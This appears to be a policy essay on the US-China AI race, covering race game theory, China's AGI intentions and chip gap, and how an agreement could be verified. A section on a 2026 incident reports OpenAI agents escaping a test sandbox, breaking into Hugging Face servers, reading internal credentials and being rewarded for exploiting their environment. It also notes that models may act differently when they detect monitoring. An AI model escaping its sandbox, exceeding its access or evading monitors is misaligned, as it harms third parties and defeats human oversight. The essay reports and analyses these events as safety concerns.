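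A lab might also test a model thoroughly, find that its safeguards don't work yet, and release it anyway because a rival is about to release one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The same pressure makes misuse more likely when it leads a company to release a model before its filters are good enough to stop people from planning cyberattacks with it.

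Security takes time too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could get one to level 4. But fear of Chinese spies is one of the best reasons a lab has to spend money on security, and Aschenbrenner would accept labs moving 10% slower to make them more secure. Competition between American companies also makes labs hurry, but with less fear of spies to motivate spending on security.

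Finally, racing lets dangerous abilities reach other people sooner. OpenAI has written that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay within a few leading American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. If the leading labs move faster, everyone behind them probably does too, and defenders have less time to prepare. An all-out race between governments could make misuse by criminals less likely, though, even as it made loss of control more likely. Companies now publish the weights of many strong models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think they would be unlikely to do so in such a race.

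### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed as a game. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

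A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gives up only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

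With a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 1, the winner's AI has a 10 percent chance of being safe. With the same lead and *e* = 0.25, the chance is 40 percent. In that case the follower gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 by giving up and just under 0.3 by overtaking, so it gives up. These are the chances that the winner's AI is safe for a few other values:

| Lead (Δ) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
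| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Nobody knows the real values, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The important result is that doubling the lead doubles safety (up to the maximum), and so does halving the hostility. Aschenbrenner can cite the formula to support a longer lead, which gives time for caution, while Brundage and Werner can cite it to support reassuring Beijing.

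The formula supports Brundage and Werner a little more than it first appears to. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but only the follower's hostility enters the calculation above, because the follower decides whether to overtake. If the United States is ahead, how safe it can be without being overtaken depends on how much the Chinese government minds an American victory, not on how much Americans fear a Chinese one. A policy that widens the lead but also frightens China could therefore leave safety unchanged. If the lead goes from 0.1 to 0.2 while the follower's *e* goes from 0.4 to 0.8, safety stays at 25 percent.

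Lower hostility also makes an agreement more attractive. With a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 0.25, the leader can expect 0.4 from the race and the follower 0.3. If both could commit to full safety, the leader would still win and get 1, while the follower would get 0.75. At *e* = 1, the follower gets nothing with or without an agreement, so it has no reason to sign one.

### More teams and more information

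Adding teams makes the public-information race more dangerous, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. Suppose that *e* = 1 and that teams differ in skill by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with five. This counts in favor of mergers, either between American labs, as in Aschenbrenner's Project, or between an American lab and a Chinese one. It also suggests that competition among American companies could matter as much as competition with China.

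Surprisingly, disaster is less likely in the paper's model when the teams know less. In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster falls from 42 percent when each team knows both teams' capabilities to 33 percent when each knows only its own. It falls to zero when neither team knows even its own capability, because the risk of cutting corners then outweighs the gain and both take full precautions.

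The teams in this game have no agreement to keep, so the result doesn't necessarily weaken the case for openness between the United States and China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes newer work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to hold back together. The two results are compatible because a team is tempted to cut corners when it knows its rival is close, but also finds it hard to trust the restraint of a rival it can't see. Openness is therefore safest when it comes with agreed limits.

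### What the race model leaves out

The model's biggest limitation is that it treats the lead as fixed. A real follower can hire more people, build more data centers or steal an AI model when it sees the leader pulling away. If China matched every American effort, both countries would spend more and the lead would stay the same.

In the game, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the game then ends. In reality, a Chinese lab could have an accident a year after an American lab had safely reached AGI, which is close to Adler's worry about the day after. The game also leaves out misuse by third parties. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another simplification, the assumption that a disaster hurts every team equally.

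The teams also can't do research that would make safety measures slow them down less. Astral Codex Ten claims that safety measures barely slow AI down. If so, a lab gains very little by skimping on them, and Armstrong and colleagues agree that the danger is low in that case.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) drops the assumption that the leader always wins when capabilities are public. In its model, being ahead only makes victory more likely. A country that races gains speed over a rival that pauses, but gives up some safety. According to the paper's subtitle, self-interest "could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence". The result depends on how much winning is worth, which Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about.

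Experimental evidence on how followers behave is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. Each round, a player could make a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

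Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had chosen it, and that players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead.

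The result about opponents is fairly solid, but the one about being behind is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the fullest analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab that loses control of its AI puts everyone at risk. Still, if labs that are behind act as the players did, a longer American lead might make American labs more careful and Chinese labs less so.

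### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts ten miles away should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a country should race less the closer the contest is, because it is more likely to lose. They were writing soon after DeepSeek released R1, which many Americans took as a reason to race harder.

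The footrace analogy on its own is an argument about the danger of losing. The danger of accidents makes it stronger, because if running also carried a one-in-five chance of killing both runners, even the one near the finish might want to call off the race.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no finish line and that each increase in a country's lead may be worth more than the last. An AI 5 percent better than a rival's might improve a country's chances in a war by 5 percent, and one 10 percent better might improve them by 20 percent. They call this momentum. They reply that two countries gain the least from a small step forward when they are level, and that each can cancel the other's step by matching it.

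This argument isn't quite convincing. The first small step is worth more than its immediate benefit because a country has to take it to reach the later, more valuable ones. With momentum, a tie could be the most tempting time to push ahead. If one country stops while the other continues, the one that stopped falls behind.

Goldstein and Salib themselves say that if winning and losing were the only options, both sides should "run like mad". Their case for canceling the race depends on each side being able to confirm that the other has stopped, or on a joint lab good enough that neither would want to race in secret. It also depends on the race being close. They thought the best Chinese model was still a generation behind the best American one, and a side with a clear lead has less reason to cancel.

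### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's, because it makes catastrophes more likely, the benefits of winning are smaller than they seem, and there are better options. For most of the paper, they grant that AGI may come soon and that a rival could use it to dominate the world.

Former AI lab staff who oppose the race framing list several possible catastrophes: AI takes over, someone misuses AI they control, a country attacks to stop its rival from getting AGI, rapid change breaks down institutions, or competition pushes people to gradually hand power to AI. For illustration, if these were five independent risks of 5 percent each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 percent. If racing doubled each risk, that chance would rise to about 41 percent. Solving alignment, which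 means getting AI to do what its makers intend, would deal directly only with takeover. The other risks need laws, treaties and new habits, which take time however good the AI is.

The best reply is that if one country races, it creates most of these risks whatever its rival does, so a country that holds back alone gives up the lead for a small gain in safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They reply that no country can be certain, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. People who favor speed also say that slowing AI would slow safety research, because safety researchers need to study advanced AI. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but it doesn't apply to work on treaties.

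Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. It might need a much larger one, and a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centers before it got there. An intelligence explosion might produce such a lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting AI.

If the United States would struggle to dominate, China would too, which makes coming second less frightening. This weakens one way a supporter could defend racing, which is to say that the aim is to stop China from dominating and that even a small chance of permanent Chinese rule is worth a great deal of effort to prevent.

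### Why the argument depends on cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice between racing and holding back as a table of payoffs, which they revise as they go. They start with the view of people who favor racing, in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither races than if both do.

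After arguing that racing is riskier and the prize smaller, they cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That's true in the strict sense, but racing still looks like the better choice because it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

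This step could have been stronger. If domination is unlikely, the country that holds back while its rival races shouldn't still get a payoff of 0. If its payoff were more than 1, holding back would be the safer choice.

Instead, they raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when neither country races, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own and make war less likely. Each country should then hold back if it thinks its rival will, which with these numbers means if it thinks the chance of that is above one in three. They mean the numbers only as a ranking, so the exact threshold isn't meaningful. But by their own ranking, the risks of racing aren't reason enough to stop without some prospect of cooperation.

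They don't estimate how likely that cooperation is. RAND built a deliberately neutral model of the same choice, weighing the benefit of getting AGI first against risks such as war and uncontrolled AI. It found that incentives would probably keep favoring acceleration, which is a serious objection to the claim that racing is in nobody's interest. However, the model uses the benefits and risks that governments perceive, so a frightening enough accident could change the result.

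### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an accident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said they did this as a byproduct of trying to solve the test. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' real abilities, and later concluded that the protections on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

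OpenAI had warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in late May an OpenAI team noticed models reaching the open internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

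Bad training incentives, weak isolation and a poor decision about an alert are enough to explain the break-in without a race. The lab was running this test to find out how dangerous the models were, which a lab skipping safety tests to save time would not have done. Hurry may have made the decision about the alert worse, since a team with time to spare might have stopped the test in June to investigate, but people also misjudge alerts when they aren't in a hurry.

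OpenAI wasn't unusual in this, as the evaluator METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Competitive pressure could explain that, and so could similarities in how the companies train their agents. Every frontier lab has competitors, so there is no lab without that pressure to compare them with.

Anthropic's incidents look even more like ordinary error. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and disclosed three escapes, which happened because someone had set up the network isolation wrongly at an outside testing partner. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

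### The pauses

Competition does not always override caution, since OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the break-in. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones went ahead.

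OpenAI acted partly because of the break-in and partly because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company would expand its testing and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. This is a documented case of a lab doing more testing during a race.

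But Astra came out on September 3, less than four weeks later, according to Curi and colleagues. Three days after that, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

On September 20 another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, takes this as a sign that the improvements announced in August were insufficient. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again, and said it wouldn't resume until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system for other gaps by attacking it. The August work did make the response faster. According to 北京商报, monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers had the alert three minutes later, whereas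 in the summer there had been warnings for weeks.

The second escape suggests that the first pause, at two weeks, was too short. A company with no competitors might have paused for longer, but that is a guess, since OpenAI may have believed it had fixed the problem. Both pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they are better evidence that labs respond to accidents than that labs prevent them.

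### Which race?

The clearest broken safety commitment dates from 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that OpenAI never kept the promise. The company broke up the team in 2024. Safety researchers who resigned that year complained that commercial release schedules were taking priority over safety, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats their resignations as evidence that labs trade safety for speed.

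That suggests rivalry between companies, or just the wish to make money, more than rivalry with China. In early 2024, most Americans in the field thought China was well behind. Coxon's complaint two years later was also about OpenAI and Anthropic.

The best evidence of China's influence is Altman's decision to bring some releases forward after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Even this is ambiguous, because OpenAI might have reacted the same way to an American company with a similarly cheap and popular product.

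China matters more when governments decide whether to make the labs slow down. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump agreed with Xi in September to share information about AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and said people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

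In Armstrong and colleagues' game, the leader would use a lead like that to be more careful, but Trump wants to keep it. If the US government won't use a large lead to improve safety, extending it won't prevent accidents unless the labs slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI did for two weeks in July.

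## Is China racing for AGI, and how close is it?

Trump's remark that the United States leads "by a lot" is about capability. The race framing also assumes intention, that China is trying to reach AGI first. A country can have one without the other. It could end up close behind the leader while mainly wanting better factories, or be desperate to win but have too few chips.

### What the government says it wants

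Chinese officials write about AI mostly as a way to make the economy more productive. The AI+ Initiative, which leaves AGI out, aims to get AI into manufacturing, health care, research, schools and public services. According to Transformer, China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI but says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. Even this may sound grander in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a technology with many uses.

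Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), says they care more about making models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into robots and other machines. Robotics is a priority in the Five-Year Plan and a main target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer much the same, saying the Party has long asked what a technology could do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

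Party publications mostly fit this reading. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a Party journal feature on what people need as AI gets stronger, Yang Jianlei calls AI a tool of production and warns against treating it as digital life. He hopes China can avoid what he sees as the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. People's Daily Online's *The intelligent economy* (2026) cites robotic arms and driverless mining trucks as examples of China's progress.

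These are public documents, but they aren't just for show. Ministries and local governments use national plans to decide what to fund, so a plan that hid the leadership's real priority would send much of the money to the wrong place. The government's conduct also matches its plans. Transformer found no concerted move to bring the country's computing power together, which a state AGI project would probably need. (Whether China is actually better at spreading AI through its economy is less clear. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict each other.)

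Chinese military writers do talk about a race. *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (中国军网, November 2026), a commentary from the army's newspaper, compares preparing for AI warfare to a quiz in which the first to buzz gets to answer. It warns that a force half a beat behind would find it very hard to catch up. The language is as blunt as Washington's, but the subject is drones, sensors and command systems, not AGI. The commentary also criticizes some units for planning operations by old habits despite having new equipment.

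### The *Qiushi* article

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. Much of it covers familiar problems such as deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the divide between rich and poor countries. But Qing also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

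*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

*Qiushi*'s website had already discussed loss of control in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which asks who is to blame if AI gets out of control, Zhong Yan cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also quoted Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are mostly projection, whereas Qing gives no opposing view. On November 27 the website repeated the warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version of Qing's article, so it probably published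 the warning deliberately.

Neither writer calls for slowing AI development. Zhong says refusing to develop it is certainly not the answer. Qing wants firm safety limits but also room for industry to experiment. He blames distrust between great powers on "individual countries" that impose export controls. The article proposes that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disease monitoring, and build trust from there.

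Kokotajlo said in July that Chinese leaders probably did not take loss of control very seriously. The *Qiushi* article is some evidence that this is changing, though one sentence in a journal doesn't show what Xi thinks. The effect of such a change is also unclear, because a government that expects an intelligence explosion has new reasons both to want limits on AI and to try to build advanced AI first. Aschenbrenner could cite the article as a sign that the Party is starting to take AGI seriously, as he predicted.

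At least one researcher in China's state system has tried to avoid choosing between speed and restraint. Fan Yaolin, who works at a research center of the industry ministry, wrote in November that people should want AGI only if they can observe it, trace what it has done and constrain it. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of AGI Do We Need", 2026), Fan argues that developers can't build AGI first and rely on guardrails later, because a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. Adler and Brundage say something similar about American labs.

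### What the companies say

The heads of Chinese AI companies sound much more like their American rivals. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* quotes Eddie Wu of Alibaba predicting that AI will "march toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He expects ASI to help cure diseases and make interstellar travel possible. DeepSeek also talks about trying to achieve AGI.

Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has been the most specific. In a July 2026 letter, he told employees about a two-year plan to put the company's resources into long tasks, teams of AI agents that manage themselves, models that fully train themselves, and safety. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reported the plan in English. *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), an analysis of the letter by the Chinese outlet 字母榜, calls Zhipu the Chinese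 company most like Anthropic. Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) reports that by November, Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

Other Chinese developers share this interest in self-improvement, the mechanism behind Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum in March that there was already an "actionable path" to self-improvement. In September, "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies, described five stages by which AI could learn to improve itself without people, according to *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (CNA,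 2026).

Such talk also helps raise money, as it does in California. In an August newspaper article, Tang called AGI the commanding height of future industry, admitted that China was still behind and asked for more state support, according to a summary in 光明网's *【理论学术动态导读】坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026). But Zhipu also has money to spend. In July it sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion, or about US$4 billion, and said it would spend all the proceeds by the end of 2027. According to Transformer, Zhipu had previously raised around $2 billion in total, including in its initial public offering.

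The companies don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing AGI institute, doubts that bigger language models will lead to AGI, and he and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think AGI will need to interact with the physical world. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to match people but don't think much about AI that far surpasses them. Wu is an obvious exception. If the impression is broadly right, Chinese developers could be working hard on self-improving AI without expecting the decisive advantage or the loss of control that Americans associate with it.

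### Whose aims count?

People who say that China isn't racing for AGI tend to cite its government, while the case that America is racing rests largely on its companies, so the comparison isn't fair. The White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan didn't expect AGI soon either, and their policy was mainly about selling American technology. Judging by official plans, neither country was clearly racing for AGI in 2025, but both were if company ambitions are the test, though the Chinese companies had much less to spend.

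Zhipu can reasonably be described as racing for AGI, but the word fits the AI+ Initiative poorly. The claim that "China" is racing doesn't distinguish between the two. It also leaves out whether the state will decide to fully back the companies, which would matter most.

Aschenbrenner's reply to this evidence is that China's intentions can change. He claimed that Beijing would go all out once it saw what AGI could do, not that it was already doing so in 2024. The 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project* calls China a genuine competitor because it has the talent, the energy and, for now, the chips. A planner who reasons this way gives China's capabilities more weight than its stated intentions.

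China's chip industry shows how quickly priorities can change. China had set ambitious goals for chips in 2014, but Chan says two rounds of American controls made self-sufficiency a top priority. He describes a "Manhattan Project-like" program to make nearly everything in the chip supply chain in China. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 percent.

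Both sides can use this example. It supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the Chinese state can mobilize fast, and it suggests that even if China isn't interested in AGI today, that could change quickly. But American pressure set off the acceleration, as Brundage and Werner's theory of a security dilemma predicts. If Washington announced a crash program to reach superintelligence and dominate China, the chip precedent suggests Beijing would respond with its own.

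A hawk could also say that a serious Chinese AGI project would be secret, as the Manhattan Project was. That is possible, and public plans can't rule it out. But if both mentioning AGI and omitting it count as proof of a race, open or secret, the claim can't be disproved. Physical evidence is more useful because large data centers are hard to hide, and a government assembling enough chips to overtake American labs would probably have to take them from companies that would notice. A small secret team using ordinary commercial data centers would be much harder to spot, but it would also be much less likely to win.

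### How far behind Chinese models are

In his April testimony, Chan said China's top models were "several months or more" behind the American frontier. American models had a clear lead on a wide range of tests, from math to long tasks that AI agents carry out on their own. He thinks Chinese labs have probably stayed this close through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power in other countries and distillation (training on the outputs of better models).

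Chinese commentators stress how fast the gap is closing. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), a survey of AI and its governance, Zhou Li points out that Kimi K3, which Beijing's Moonshot AI released in July, came fourth of 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhou also says Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one test of finding software flaws, though a single test doesn't show that a model matches theirs overall.

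Kimi K3 also shows how Chinese labs manage with less computing power. By Zhou's figures, it has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only about 104 billion of them, or roughly 4 percent, at a time. Chan says Chinese labs rely heavily on this design because it makes a very large model much cheaper to run.

### Why the real gap may be different

Public tests leave out models that labs haven't released, and American labs have sometimes held back their best. CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* includes a spring 2026 news clip reporting that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public. Chow reports that Anthropic released it publicly in June, so a comparison of public models in May would not have included it.

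Suppose an American lab finishes a model four months before releasing it, while a Chinese lab releases its best model immediately. If the Chinese model comes out three months after the American one, the Chinese lab is seven months behind. But if the American lab releases immediately and the Chinese lab waits three months, both labs finished at the same time. A ranking of public models would show a three-month gap in both cases.

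Copying could make Chinese labs look stronger than they are. Anthropic has accused several of them, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation. Chan agrees that this happened and wants American companies to stop it, but thinks it can't explain most of the progress, because distillation improves a model only so far and Chinese labs have published real innovations. Even so, a lab that trails by several months with the help of American models might progress more slowly if it had to lead.

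Measuring the gap in months also overlooks Brundage's point that the country with more chips can run more copies of a model. If those copies do AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, two countries with equally good models could progress at very different rates.

### Chips and money

The United States is much further ahead on computing power. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. Chan told Congress that if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

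Chinese chip production is growing from a low base. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. These 1.25 million chips are each much weaker than Nvidia's best. If three of them did the work of one American chip (a made-up ratio), they would equal about 420,000 American chips, spread among many customers. If AGI takes millions of chips, as Amodei predicted, domestic production alone would not have been enough in 2026.

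The main bottleneck is manufacturing. China can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so its factories make advanced chips with older machines, which wastes more chips and costs more. Even so, they are trying to increase production fivefold within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

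China's great advantage is electricity. The country added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has added as much as the entire US grid. Aschenbrenner was right in 2024 to worry about this, but more electricity doesn't help train a model without chips. Export controls on chips have therefore delayed China somewhat, as he and Amodei hoped. The controls have also pushed Chinese labs to work with Chinese chipmakers, which could leave the United States with less influence later.

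### What follows for the argument over racing

If the American lead is only several months, the six-month safety pause Aschenbrenner had in mind could use up all of it. Four years after the 2022 export controls, such a lead would be far short of the two years he called healthy, though Washington has also loosened those controls. Aschenbrenner could answer that a short lead is why the United States should build faster and tighten security at its labs. His best evidence is the American advantage in computing power, which could turn a lead of months into one of years if AI starts doing most of the research.

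A short American lead supports Brundage's argument. He had seen other companies match OpenAI's advances within months, and Chinese labs have continued to match them that quickly despite having less computing power. This makes a lasting American monopoly look unlikely, at least before an intelligence explosion.

Adler's premise that China would reach AGI soon after the United States also looks stronger. If China is only months behind, an American victory could settle things only during that short lead. But a narrow gap also makes Americans more afraid of losing, which may make them less willing to consider Adler's questions about what happens next.

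The evidence on China's intentions also helps the critics. If Beijing mainly wants economic growth, the United States has less reason to skip safety work to beat it to AGI. Brundage and Werner hope to reassure China before it mobilizes, which is more realistic if it hasn't already done so. But China might not slow down even if the United States did. Graylin calls the belief that China wouldn't slow down "complete BS", but a government that wants AI for its factories has little reason to stop improving it just because Americans have.

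China's focus on the economy also creates a problem for Adler's idea of mutual containment. A government that isn't trying to build superintelligence would give up little by promising not to build it. But if it also doesn't believe anyone else will build it soon, it gains little from an American promise, and it would resist any limit that also covered the general-purpose models its factories and hospitals use. Chinese leaders would have more reason to accept such a limit if they came to share the fear expressed in the *Qiushi* article.

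## Could an agreement with China be checked and kept?

Even if Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI, they wouldn't restrain their own labs on an American promise alone, and Washington wouldn't rely on a Chinese one. How much each side needs to check depends on what they have promised. A country that breaks an agreement to report accidents leaves its rival about where it was before, but one that secretly builds superintelligence after agreeing not to might be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

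### What each kind of agreement would require

The easiest thing for the two countries to agree on is telling each other when something goes wrong. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing channel modeled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part, and the two sides would consult after an incident. Neither government would have to look inside the other's labs, but to pass on a warning, each would have to know what was happening in its own. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, and let the test continue.

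Checking compliance with shared safety standards requires a close look at the labs. Suppose both countries promise to test every frontier model for the ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails. American officials would want to know that a Chinese lab had run the test properly and had released the same model it tested. Amodei has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that these evaluators would have access to internal models, logs and communications. Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that this works inside a lab but not between rivals, because Washington would still have to believe what evaluators in Beijing reported.

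Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the two governments to agree in advance to slow or stop specified kinds of AI development if certain warning signs appear. One sign is a sudden jump in a company's use of chips, which outsiders might notice. Another, a rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, is probably more important, but only people inside the company can measure it.

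A limit on large training runs requires the parties to know where the chips are and what is running on them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any run above a certain size before it starts. Companies would keep records that they couldn't secretly alter, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. This would give each side a warning without capping what the other may build. It would be less restrictive than a ban on large runs, but inspectors would have to do much the same work.

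The hardest agreement to check is a halt to some kinds of AI. A lab can prove that it did a training run by producing the records, but to prove that nobody in the country did a forbidden one, a government has to account for every place where it could have happened. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this imbalance among the main challenges of checking AI agreements.

It also creates a difficulty for Adler's example of AI that attacks nuclear command systems. China would give up less under a ban on that one ability than under a ban on all advanced AI. But the narrower ban may be one of the hardest to check, because a specialized military model may not take much computing power, and the best-developed verification methods are designed to catch projects that use thousands of chips for months.

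### How inspectors would check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give one of the most detailed accounts of how checking could work. Brundage is a co-author. The paper divides the job into four questions:

1. Did the declared computing really happen as declared?
2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centers do anything else?
4. Are there any data centers or large collections of chips that nobody declared?

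A country that wants to cheat will do it wherever it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the country would build a hidden data center, and the system as a whole would catch cheating only about 30 percent of the time.

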